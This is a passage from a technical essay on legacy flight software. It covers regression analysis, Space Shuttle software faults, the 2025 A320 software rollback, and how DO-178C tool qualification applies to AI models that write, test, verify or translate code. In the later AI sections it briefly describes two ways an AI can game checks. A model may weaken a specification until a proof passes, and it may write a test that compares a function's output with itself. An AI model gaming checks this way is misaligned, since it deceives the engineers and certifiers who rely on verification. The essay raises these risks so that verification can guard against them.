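| Existing tests | Which tests are out of date or missing | New and corrected tests |

The analyst also has to consider changes outside the source code, because a new compiler version, a different processor or a new data file can change what the program does.

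A change can make software less safe even if the software still works. Under the order, a timing margin below 10% or a memory margin below 5% counts as a possible threat to safety. For example, if a program must finish its calculations every 50 milliseconds and takes at most 44, its margin is 12%. A change that adds two milliseconds reduces the margin to 8%. The program still finishes on time, but the next change could make it miss its deadline.

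The results divide the software into parts that need different amounts of testing. Suppose that engineers change an aircraft's landing software so that it needs two sensor readings, rather than one, to decide that a wheel has touched down:

- The touchdown routine has changed, so it needs the full set of tests for its level, including structural coverage.
- The routines for the ground spoilers and reverse thrust have not changed, but they now receive the answer later. They need tests of their requirements and of their connections with the touchdown routine. They may not need new coverage measurements of their internal code.
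- A maintenance log that shares no data, memory or critical timing with any of these routines keeps its existing approval.

Engineers call the repeated tests regression testing. They may range from a test of one routine to a flight test, depending on how far the effects of the change spread.

The order rules out counting lines of code to decide whether a change is minor, consistent with Bairnsfather's warning from the F-8 project. An example of a minor change is a new control gain (the strength of the software's response) within a range engineers have already tested. Once the FAA accepts that a change is minor, the applicant can make it without further review.

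### Three Shuttle changes

NASA did not work under DO-178, but its records show how good this kind of analysis would have to be to catch real faults. Orr describes three cases in which a change to PASS, the Shuttle's main flight program, created a danger to the crew.

**50788: a constant with the wrong units.** In some emergencies, PASS fired 20 steering jets to burn off propellant. It was supposed to stop once the vehicle's acceleration from the thickening air exceeded 0.05 g. For the fifth flight, programmers turned this fixed limit into a value that engineers could load for each mission. The requirements gave the limit in feet per second squared, while the code expected a number in g:

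0.05 × 32.2 ≈ 1.61.

Nobody converted the value, so PASS would have waited for 1.61 g, about 32 times the intended limit. The jets could have lost their propellant supply, and switching to the backup computer would not have restored it. IBM considered the change so simple that it inspected the code but did not test it before releasing the software. The crew simulator exposed the fault on 7 October 1982, five weeks before the flight.

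A change impact analysis should have caught this under interfaces, because the code and the data came from different people. It should also have led to a test. The fault would have appeared every time in this kind of propellant dump, so one run with the real mission data was enough to find it, but the program would have passed if a tester had typed in 0.05 instead.

Problem **56938** arose from many small changes to timing. PASS separated the boosters and fuel tank by sending an "arm" command and then a "fire" command to a device called the Master Events Controller. As changes accumulated after the first flight, two parts of PASS could run in the same 40-millisecond cycle, which lengthened the delay between the commands. Orr puts the chance of this at 1 in 6.

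The first mission at risk was STS-41D. Its computers stopped a launch attempt in June 1984, about six seconds before lift-off, for an unrelated reason. Engineers noticed the timing problem in July but believed the controller would tolerate the delay. A hardware test on 27 August showed that it would not, and NASA held the launch until 30 August while IBM prepared a correction. If the June launch had gone ahead and the separation had failed, the crew would have had only four seconds to switch to the backup.

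This fault is harder to catch because no single change caused it. An analyst comparing each release with the one before could correctly report a small effect every time. Comparing each release with the original timing, or with a written limit on the delay, would have helped, but it would also have required knowing the controller's true tolerance, which engineers learned only by testing the device. The FAA's order addresses this kind of accumulation by including the number of earlier changes among the facts that affect how to treat a new one.

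Fault 100775 had previously been harmless. Each Shuttle computer kept two copies of a record showing which data buses it commanded. If the copies differed while the computer was handling an input or output error, the computer stopped. A routine that prepared telemetry sometimes borrowed data needed for the first copy and left a zero in its place, although routines were required to restore such data after use.

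This did no harm on the early flights because reassigning a bus had priority over other traffic, so the telemetry routine could not run while a reassignment request was waiting. Before STS-9, programmers changed the priorities to make the timing of flight-control data more regular. The telemetry routine could then run during the wait, and the two copies could end up different.

Orr lists 17 flights that carried the fault in this dangerous form. In October 1986, operators of the crew simulator disabled part of one computer in a set of three. That computer dropped out as expected, but the other two stopped as well, although the backup would have worked.

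Nobody had edited the telemetry routine, so an analysis limited to the edited code would have classed it as unaffected. The analyst needed to work out what the old priorities had prevented, list every routine that could now run during the wait, and check which of them shared data with the waiting request. Testing alone was a poor way to find the fault because the dangerous period lasted 3 milliseconds in every 160. Even 50 runs at random times would have had only about a 61% chance of hitting it.

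A related fault, 100781, became dangerous without any new change to the code. Programmers had introduced it for the fifth flight, in the guidance for an emergency landing across the Atlantic, but the data loaded for each mission kept the faulty code from running. In 1987 new mission data allowed it to run, and the guidance failed in crew training. An analyst who doesn't check how a data update affects the code would miss such a fault.

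### The A320's return to an earlier version

In November 2025, Airbus responded to a problem with a software change by undoing the change. On 30 October, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to a copy of the US National Transportation Safety Board's text in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

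The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) reports in its notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, that the event lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened as control passed from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. In its own report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause, and mechanics replaced it.

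On 28 November Airbus told airlines to act, and the same day EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025) ordered them to replace software standard L104 with L103+ before an aircraft's next flight after 29 November. Airlines could still make up to three flights without passengers to get an aircraft to a repair base. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reversed the versions, naming L104 as the one to install, so it is better to work from the directive itself.

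Airbus's request covered around 6,000 aircraft worldwide. L104 was a concern only in certain configurations. Among the models with older engines, for example, Airbus's *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) lists aircraft that combined L104 with either upturned wingtips or a load alleviation function, which reduces the forces on the wings. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the software version alone whether an aircraft was affected.

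Investigators have not established the cause. Airbus's public explanation was solar radiation. The safety board does not mention radiation in its text, and describes "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. The two explanations are compatible, since radiation could have corrupted the data and a weakness in the software could have let the bad data move the elevators. The investigation was still open in August 2026, and investigators had also sent other parts from the aircraft to their manufacturers for examination.

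Responsibility for the software was also divided. Thales makes the ELAC but said it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*). Before planning any change to an old unit, an assessor should find out which company holds the requirements, source code and test records.

Airlines could return to L103+ because this earlier approved version was still available to install. The return was itself a change, with its own effects to analyse. Airbus had introduced L104 as part of a safety improvement, so aircraft that returned to L103+ may have lost some protection. EASA's replacement directive of July 2026 also required airlines to amend the flight manuals of affected aircraft. That directive accepts later units, so airlines need not keep the older version permanently.

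### Whether to leave old software alone

The A320 case appears to support the common advice not to change software that works. The Shuttle's record supports it only in part. Of the 15 potentially fatal faults that Orr describes individually, four were dangerous from the first flight. Later changes to code or data introduced the other 11 or made them dangerous.

Testing caught most of the 11 faults that came from changes. Eight never reached a launch attempt, one reached the launch pad on STS-41D, and two flew. All four of the original faults flew, three of them on at least 24 missions each. IBM's verifiers concentrated on changed code and the code around it, so an old fault elsewhere in the program could survive for years. These counts come from one unusually careful programme and leave out the faults IBM removed before the first flight. They still suggest that fewer people examine code that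 is left alone.

Re-examining approved software can reveal faults that earlier checks did not find. While preparing PASS for the Shuttle's new computers in 1986, engineers found three dangerous faults in software that had already flown. One was the invalid actuator number that could overwrite the operating system's tables, and another was the propellant fault that the 1981 search had missed.

Repairs can introduce new faults. In the same period, NASA and IBM changed the propellant code to handle the switch from one kind of emergency abort to another. Every change to the logic was correct, but the programmers left out some initial settings. This omission caused fault 100762, which could again leave the steering jets without propellant. NASA's avionics laboratory found it in September 1987, a year before the next flight.

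For a known fault, a rough calculation can help. Let *p* be the chance per flight that the fault destroys the vehicle, *q* the chance that a repair introduces a new fault that testing misses, and *r* the chance per flight that the new fault destroys the vehicle. If the repair removes the old fault, it makes flying safer when:

*p* > *q* × *r*.

Suppose that *q* is 1 in 50 and *r* is 1 in 1,000, so the repair adds an average risk of 1 in 50,000 per flight. Repairing a fault with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per flight would divide that risk by 50, but repairing one with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would double it. These figures are invented, and real ones would be uncertain, but the calculation shows why better testing of repairs makes more faults worth correcting.

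The Shuttle programme used firmer rules. It required a correction for any fault that could destroy the vehicle in a permitted operating scenario, however unlikely, or prevent the mission from meeting its objectives. It usually accepted a fault with minor effects or a workaround, and told the crew about it. A potentially fatal fault could go into a less urgent class if reasonable, established procedures ruled out the conditions that triggered it, but it stayed in the most serious class if the crew had to do something unusual to avoid it. This test is sensible for any workaround, because people forget unusual instructions under pressure.

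When a processor is no longer available, the owner has to replace it, and this counts as a change even if the source code stays the same. A faster processor can alter the order in which tasks finish, so the old evidence about timing may no longer apply. Replacement can also bring benefits. The Shuttle's new computers were up to three times as fast and had more than twice the memory. Their operating system also used one shared routine for reassigning buses, which happened to remove fault 100775.

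Lost expertise is a less visible problem. A team that leaves its software alone for 20 years may find that nobody can run the old compiler or explain a timing limit. The team then no longer meets the FAA's condition that its plans and tools be usable, so even a one-line repair requires updating its processes to DO-178C. The repair also becomes more dangerous, because a change impact analysis depends on people knowing which parts of the program affect one another.

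An owner who decides against changing approved software can limit the loss of knowledge about how to rebuild and test it by practising. Once a year, the team could rebuild the approved version from its source code, compare the result bit for bit with the copy in service, and rerun a sample of the tests. Someone who has never done this should do the work while an experienced engineer watches, so that the team finds missing instructions while someone can still supply them.

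## Changing or translating old flight code with AI tools

An AI model can draft a repair to an old program, write tests for it, or translate the whole program into a modern language. The owner then has to decide how much of that output to check. For civil aircraft, DO-178C's rules for software tools already govern that decision, though its committee wrote them about a decade before language models could write useful code.

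### When a tool needs qualification

A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and if nobody separately verifies its output. Applicants rarely qualify a compiler, for example, because they test the executable code it produces. They usually qualify a tool that measures structural coverage, because nobody repeats the measurement by hand.

EASA (2026) applied the same test to AI in a discussion paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. An AI tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. An organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without that check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

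DO-178C has three criteria for judging the harm a defective tool could do:

- Criterion 1 applies to a tool whose output becomes part of the flight software, so it could insert a fault.
- Criterion 2 applies to a tool that automates a verification step and could miss a fault, if the applicant also uses its results to justify cutting some other step.
- Criterion 3 applies to a tool that could miss a fault but whose results replace only the step it automates.

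A static analyser that looks for numerical overflow falls under Criterion 3 if its results only replace the search for overflow during code review. If the team also relies on a clean result to skip robustness tests, Criterion 2 applies.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from 1 (most demanding) to 5. A companion standard, DO-330, lists the evidence needed for each TQL.

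| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 requires about as much evidence about the tool as Level A requires about flight software. TQL-5 mainly requires a statement of what the tool must do on the project and tests showing that it does, so the applicant needs to know little about how the supplier built it.

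For old software, the procedure for qualifying a tool depends on the standard used for the original approval. If the software was approved under DO-178 or DO-178A, the FAA tells applicants to judge any new tool by DO-178C's criteria and qualify it under DO-330. Owners of DO-178B software may keep that edition's simpler system, which has only "development" and "verification" tools, unless they want to claim equivalence with DO-178C. Qualifying a tool under DO-330 does not upgrade the old program it works on.

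### Four uses of AI

The same model can fall under different criteria depending on what engineers do with its output. These are the results for Level A software:

| Use of the AI | Criterion and level if nobody checks the output | Check that avoids qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Criterion 1, TQL-1 | Full verification, as if a person had written the code |
| Writing tests | Criterion 3, TQL-5; or Criterion 2, TQL-4, if the team cuts another step | An engineer reviews every test and expected result against the requirements |
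| Reviewing code | Criterion 3, TQL-5; or Criterion 2, TQL-4, if the team cuts another step | Engineers still carry out the whole required review |
| Suggesting where to look | None | None needed, provided that the required review still covers everything |

The last use can easily turn into the one above it. If engineers used to read all 5,000 lines of a program and now read only the 400 that the AI flagged, the AI has reduced the review, regardless of how the plan classifies its use. JUXT's search of the Apollo code needed no qualification because nobody relied on it to skip a required check.

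Fully checking generated code is slow. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, one careful reading of 50,000 lines takes 500 hours. Reviewers may also become less attentive after finding no errors in the first few thousand lines. EASA warns that people can trust an AI system too much, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres (2025) considers DO-330 qualification of language models "currently not feasible". This view suits Seres's employer, Astra Labs, which sells software for managing AI-generated documents as an alternative to qualification, but the difficulties of qualifying a language model are real.

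Engineers qualify a tool by testing it against a description of what it should do. They can write this description for a coverage tool, but they can't write a complete one for a model that accepts any request in English. EASA notes that requirements may not fully capture the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

A model can also give different outputs for the same request. Engineers can remove most of this variation by fixing the model version and its settings. A small change in wording or in the surrounding code may still produce a different answer, so success on a thousand test requests is limited evidence that the next one will succeed. By contrast, engineers can inspect a conventional analyser's algorithm and explain why it should treat similar code alike.

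Updates are a third problem, because qualification covers one version of a tool in one operating environment, and a change to either calls for a new impact analysis. The supplier of an online model may replace or withdraw it within a year or two, while the aircraft may fly for another thirty years. A model that the owner can download and store avoids this problem but not the other two.

A frozen model might be qualified at TQL-5 for a narrow job, such as checking that every routine has a header in the required format. An ordinary script could do that job too, and would be easier to qualify. A model would be harder to qualify for anything that needs judgement, because under DO-330 a tool is expected to meet its stated requirements every time, and meeting them 98% of the time is not enough.

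### Letting a separate checker decide

The alternative is to have the AI propose code and a more trustworthy checker accept or reject it. The checker might be an engineer, a set of tests or a formal verification tool. If the checker can detect what is wrong with a bad proposal, the proposal wastes time but does not reach the aircraft. The project needs evidence that the checker is reliable and can treat the model as unreliable.

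The protection a sound proof checker gives depends on what the AI wrote. If the AI wrote a proof about existing code and an existing specification, the checker will reject any mistake in the proof. If it wrote code to meet an engineer's specification, the checker will reject code that breaks the specification, but not code that misbehaves in ways the specification doesn't cover. If it wrote the specification, the checker can't detect whether the specification is wrong.

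In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) tested the riskiest of these arrangements, in which the model writes the specification. They used nine aerospace control components from Lockheed Martin, each with 41 to 251 lines of automatically generated C. For each of 58 requirements, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the English text and the code. The model restated the requirement more formally, then wrote assertions, which are statements that must be true whenever the program reaches them. A verifier called ESBMC then checked every possible execution, up to a chosen number of steps, for inputs that would make an assertion false.

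This combination settled 27 of the 58 requirements, by proof or by counterexample. CoCoSim, a NASA tool that needs people to rewrite requirements and match variables by hand, also settled 27. Both scores overstate performance, because 13 of the 27 were for an autopilot component used as training material for every tool. On the other components, each settled 14 of 45. Most of the unsettled cases ran out of computing time. A ChatGPT model did worse, producing unusable assertions for 23 requirements.

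Claude's properties were logically equivalent to the human team's for 46 of the 58 requirements. Among the differences, Claude swapped the assertions for two requirements. In another case, the requirements document described the comparison of three redundant signals incorrectly, and the automated process did not detect that the code did something else. The human team had assumed that the aircraft's weight was greater than zero, which no document stated, and Claude did not add this assumption. But the human team had also mistakenly connected a constant zero where the logic needed to add one, an error the automated version avoided.

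ESBMC also found an arithmetic fault that CoCoSim had missed. One component was supposed to select the middle of three readings, and did so by choosing the one closest to their average. With readings of about 1.8 × 10²⁴, 2 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the two small readings were lost to rounding when the three were added. The computed average was therefore a third of the largest reading, both small readings appeared equally far from it, and the program chose the wrong one. CoCoSim missed the fault because it calculated with exact fractions, which involve no rounding. A working sensor would not produce such a large reading, but this kind of component is meant to handle faulty sensors.

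### Repeating the loop until the proof succeeds

If the verifier rejects a proposal, the software can return the error to the model and ask again. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, calculate how many attempts this takes. They divide the work into four stages: writing code, compiling it, finding facts that stay true on every pass of a loop, and completing the proof. If each attempt has a probability δ of passing its stage, a stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take:

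4 ÷ δ.

The formula gives eight attempts if δ is 50% and 40 if it is 10%. The researchers' 90,000 trials matched it, but these were simulations that drew successes at random with the assumed probability. They confirm the arithmetic but do not show how a real model behaves, since a real model's repeated attempts may not be independent.

If the code contains a real fault, the right property can't be proved, and repeated failure to prove it is the useful result. But a model that is allowed to edit the property as well as the proof could keep trying until the property is weak enough to pass.

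*AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) describes a method for C programs that guards against part of this problem. The method deals with a function's "frame", meaning the memory the function may change and the inputs those changes depend on. Frames matter for old flight code because unrelated Apollo routines shared the same memory, and because Shuttle fault 54961 caused damage outside the module that testers were watching.

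Zhou and colleagues give a small example in which a proof succeeds but the specification still allows a wrong result. A function reads two numbers from a list and stores their sum at a location chosen by the calling program. An earlier AI-based tool, Preguss, wrote a specification for the function, and the verifier proved every part. If the list holds 3 and 5, and the calling program asks for the result to go into the list's second position, the function first copies 3 there, overwriting the 5, and then adds 3 and 3. It returns 6 instead of 8. The specification allows this call because it lacks the condition that the output must not overlap the list.

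AutoFraming uses conventional program analysis to produce the frame, the part of the specification that states which areas of memory must stay separate. The language model writes the rest and revises it when verification fails, but cannot remove or weaken the frame. On 84 functions from nine real programs, AutoFraming produced error-free frames for 78 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 77 with GPT-5.2, compared with 28 for Preguss. When the model wrote the frame from the analysis instead, the total fell to 54.

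The researchers left out functions that needed more elaborate definitions, so the success rate on a whole program would be lower. AutoFraming also derives its frames from the code, so if a faulty routine writes to the wrong variable, the frame may list that variable as one the routine is allowed to change. An engineer still has to check whether the routine should change it.

### Coding rules and AI reviewers

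Some checks are easy to automate but establish less about the code. One is checking compliance with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules that bans constructions likely to cause errors. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots to write checksum routines, which detect corrupted data, and to make them "100% compliant" with the rules. Each wrote between 52 and 69 lines. A static analyser found 13 violations in DeepSeek's code, 18 in ChatGPT's, 25 in Copilot's, 32 in Gemini's and 67 in Meta AI's.

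These figures come from one request to each of five early-2025 chatbots, so they are a poor guide to newer models. They also overstate the problem in some cases, since 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. When Umer pointed out another violation and quoted the rule, ChatGPT corrected it. The experiment is better evidence for running the analyser than for avoiding the chatbot. DeepSeek's code had the fewest violations but did not compile, so a low violation count is little evidence that a program works.

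An AI reviewer is weaker protection than an analyser because its own judgement needs checking. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models as reviewers of assurance cases, which are structured arguments linking claims about a system to supporting evidence. The study used four cases from medicine, computing and the car industry, four review criteria, three prompt styles and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews.

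Some reviews were useful. DeepSeek-R1's review pointed out that the case for a drug pump claimed that the pump prevented overdoses but offered no evidence. Other reviews cited parts of an argument that did not exist or missed duplicate labels that the prompt had asked about. The models' scores agreed hardly better than chance. On a scale where zero is chance agreement and one is complete agreement, the 12 results ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

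Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the defects in each case, so they could not measure what share the models missed. One researcher rated all the reviews for usefulness. An assessor could reasonably use an AI reviewer to find extra questions about an old safety argument, but a favourable review would be little reason to accept the argument.

### One model writing both the code and the tests

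Tests can check generated code only if their expected results come from a source other than that code. In an extreme example from Seres, an engineer asks an AI to write a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The AI's test runs the function on a reading of 1,000 and compares the result with an "expected" temperature, which it gets by running the same function on the same reading. The two always match, so the test can never fail, but it would still add to the structural coverage figure.

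A more realistic mistake is harder to spot. If a model confused the units of a limit, as in Shuttle fault 50788, it could write the same wrong limit into both the code and the tests, and every test would pass. Generating the tests in a new conversation may not help, because the same model could misread the limit in the same way.

Suppose that a model misreads 2% of 1,000 requirements. If its tests repeat each misreading, all 20 faults could survive testing. If a separate tester also misreads 2%, but independently, both will misread only:

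1,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.4 requirements on average.

In practice the number would probably lie between the two, because an ambiguous sentence misleads many readers. Using a second AI model gives some protection, though both models may share much of their training data. Better sources for expected results are a hand calculation from the requirement, a trusted reference program, flight data or the old software itself.

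Where DO-178C requires independence, it allows a tool to replace the second person, but this does not justify letting the code's author also be its checker. EASA's wording, "fully and independently verified", also seems to rule out an AI tool checking code it wrote.

Engineers can find ineffective tests by deliberately introducing errors into the code. If someone changes a constant in a temperature function and the test still passes, the test isn't checking the calculation properly. This method works less well when the code and the test share a misunderstanding. A test built on the wrong units would still fail when the constant changed, so it would appear sound. To catch that kind of error, someone has to check the code and the test against the requirement.

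Seres recommends recording every requirement, test and piece of code that an AI generated, and whether somebody has reviewed it. Without these records, a later assessor could mistake an AI-generated guess about a 1970s timing limit for something an engineer had established.

### Translating an old program

An owner might want to translate old flight code because its processor is out of production or because nobody can maintain code in its language. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called TRACTOR in 2024 to automate translation from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. C is much easier to translate than 1960s assembly language because C code declares the type of value each variable holds.

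Aerospace companies are also trying AI on related tasks. Critical Software supported a trial of AI-aided code repair to learn lessons for future certification, but did not use the results in production. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes specially trained models that write requirements for model-based development under DO-178C. Neither project tested translating an old flight program, which requires a longer series of checks.

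To recover the old behaviour, the team first establishes exactly which program flew and collects its surviving records. An AI can then draft a description of each routine, but that description is not a requirement until somebody confirms it from another source.

The first translation should reproduce the old program, including its known faults. If the translator also makes repairs, an engineer who finds a difference between the versions cannot tell whether it is a repair or a mistake. A first translation of Apollo 14's software, for example, would keep the fault that left the gyroscopes' LGYRO lock set. Once both versions had failed in the same way, the team would correct the new one as a separate change with its own tests.

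Engineers can check the new program by running it and the old one on the same inputs, with the old program on its original hardware or an emulator. The old program's output serves as the reference, which avoids incorrect expected results generated by an AI model. The comparison should include memory, stored state and the order of outputs as well as the final values.

Small words make this unusually powerful for old code. Apollo's computer held 15 bits of data in each word, so a routine with one input word has 32,768 possible inputs, and a routine with two has:

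2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion.

At a million comparisons a second, testing every pair of input words would take about 18 minutes. Testing every combination of three would take more than a year. Any stored value that affects the result counts as another input, so exhaustive comparison is practical for short calculations but not for a whole guidance program.

For larger routines, the team has to test a sample of inputs. If 10 million random inputs produce no mismatch, the 3 ÷ T rule used for service hours supports a claim that at most about three in 10 million inputs would give a different result, provided that the samples resemble real use. Random inputs seldom hit the exact point where a number overflows or a mode changes, so those points need separate tests.

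Apollo's computer represented a negative number by reversing every bit of the positive one. This produces two zeros, one all 0s and the other all 1s. Adding 1 and −1 gives the second, "minus zero", and one of the computer's branch instructions sends the program to different places for the two. Ordinary integers on a modern processor have only one zero, so a translation that is right for every other number could still take the wrong branch at zero.

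Apollo programmers also stored quantities such as altitude as fractions and recorded the scale factor in comments or documents, not in the number itself. If the translation uses floating-point numbers, most results will differ slightly. The team has to decide from the requirements how much difference is acceptable, preferably before seeing the results. It should also compare the old and new code over long simulated missions, because a tiny error can accumulate, as it did in the Patriot's clock.

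Greater numerical precision does not always make code safer. Mixing two precisions stopped the Shuttle's rendezvous calculation from reaching an answer in 1992, and floating-point rounding made the Lockheed Martin component select the wrong signal.

**Comparing timing.** A faster processor can change the order in which tasks run, and a translator or optimising compiler may remove a deliberate delay because it looks useless. In C, if an interrupt changes a variable that the main program is using, the compiler may let the program keep using an old copy unless programmers mark the variable as "volatile". The team therefore needs to trigger interrupts and restarts at many different points in both the old and new versions and compare how they behave.

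Even if the old and new programs produce the same results on a desktop machine, the new one may behave differently in the aircraft. Engineers still have to run it on the flight computer with the connected equipment, calculate its worst-case timing and memory use, and measure structural coverage of its code.

The old approval will be of limited help for translated code. Translation changes every line, so a change impact analysis has no unaffected code to exclude. Translation also requires a new compiler and probably a new development process, so it is hard to meet the FAA's condition that the original plans and tools still be in use. The owner will probably have to do most of the work that DO-178C requires for new software. The translation may still be worthwhile, because the old program supplies millions of expected test results that a new project would not have.

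If the owner wants only to recover lost source code, engineers may be able to test the result more strictly by compiling the recovered source with the original compiler and comparing the output bit for bit with the program that flew. Hobbyists have long used this method to rebuild the source of old video games. A perfect match proves that the source produces the right program, whether a person or an AI wrote it. It does not show that variable names or comments added by an AI are accurate, because the compiler discards them.

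### What regulators have said

By late 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA had a specific rule on using generative AI to write, test or translate flight software, so the ordinary rules on software and tool qualification apply. Most of the new material on AI in aviation concerns machine learning that runs on board the aircraft or supports its operation.

The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance is about AI in aircraft and their operation, but its advice to work within existing safety requirements and to treat AI as a tool, not a person, also fits AI engineering tools. *BWB and AI*, an article by the consultancy JDA Solutions about using AI to design a new airliner, found no FAA rule or advisory circular for judging such designs. JDA expects the FAA to hold AI-generated design data to the same safety requirements as any other design data.

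The FAA has also limited how its own staff use generative AI. Its interim notice *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applied to employees and contractors and was set to expire on 23 March 2026. According to AIN's *FAA sets interim AI policy agency personnel* (2025), staff could not cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. The notice did not govern what applicants submit, but the FAA is unlikely to welcome a submission whose only evidence is an AI's opinion.

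EASA has gone further with rules for AI products, proposing general requirements for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The proposal covers systems that learn from data, and Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA would extend the framework to generative AI later. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A planned second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds coverage of further AI techniques and more advanced automation.

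EASA treats engineering tools as a separate task. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" alongside the rulemaking in the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027. EASA's clearest guidance on the question so far is the statement about independently verified output in its September 2026 conference paper, which is not binding.

ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists two forthcoming industry standards. ED-324 covers AI in aeronautical products and was due at the end of 2026; the American body SAE will publish it as ARP6983. The draft of ISO 22440, a general standard on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix is closer to what an owner of old flight code needs, though an aviation authority would have to agree to its use.

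NASA's software engineering requirements already cover automatically generated code, regardless of the tool that produced it. Projects must verify the generated code to the same standards as handwritten code and control the versions of the tool and its inputs. Controlling the inputs is awkward with language models, because the inputs may include a long conversation as well as a specification.

EASA encourages authorities and applicants to hold early, non-binding technical discussions about new uses of AI. An owner planning to translate an old program should have these discussions before the work starts and bring a list of every step where the team intends to rely on the AI's output without checking it.
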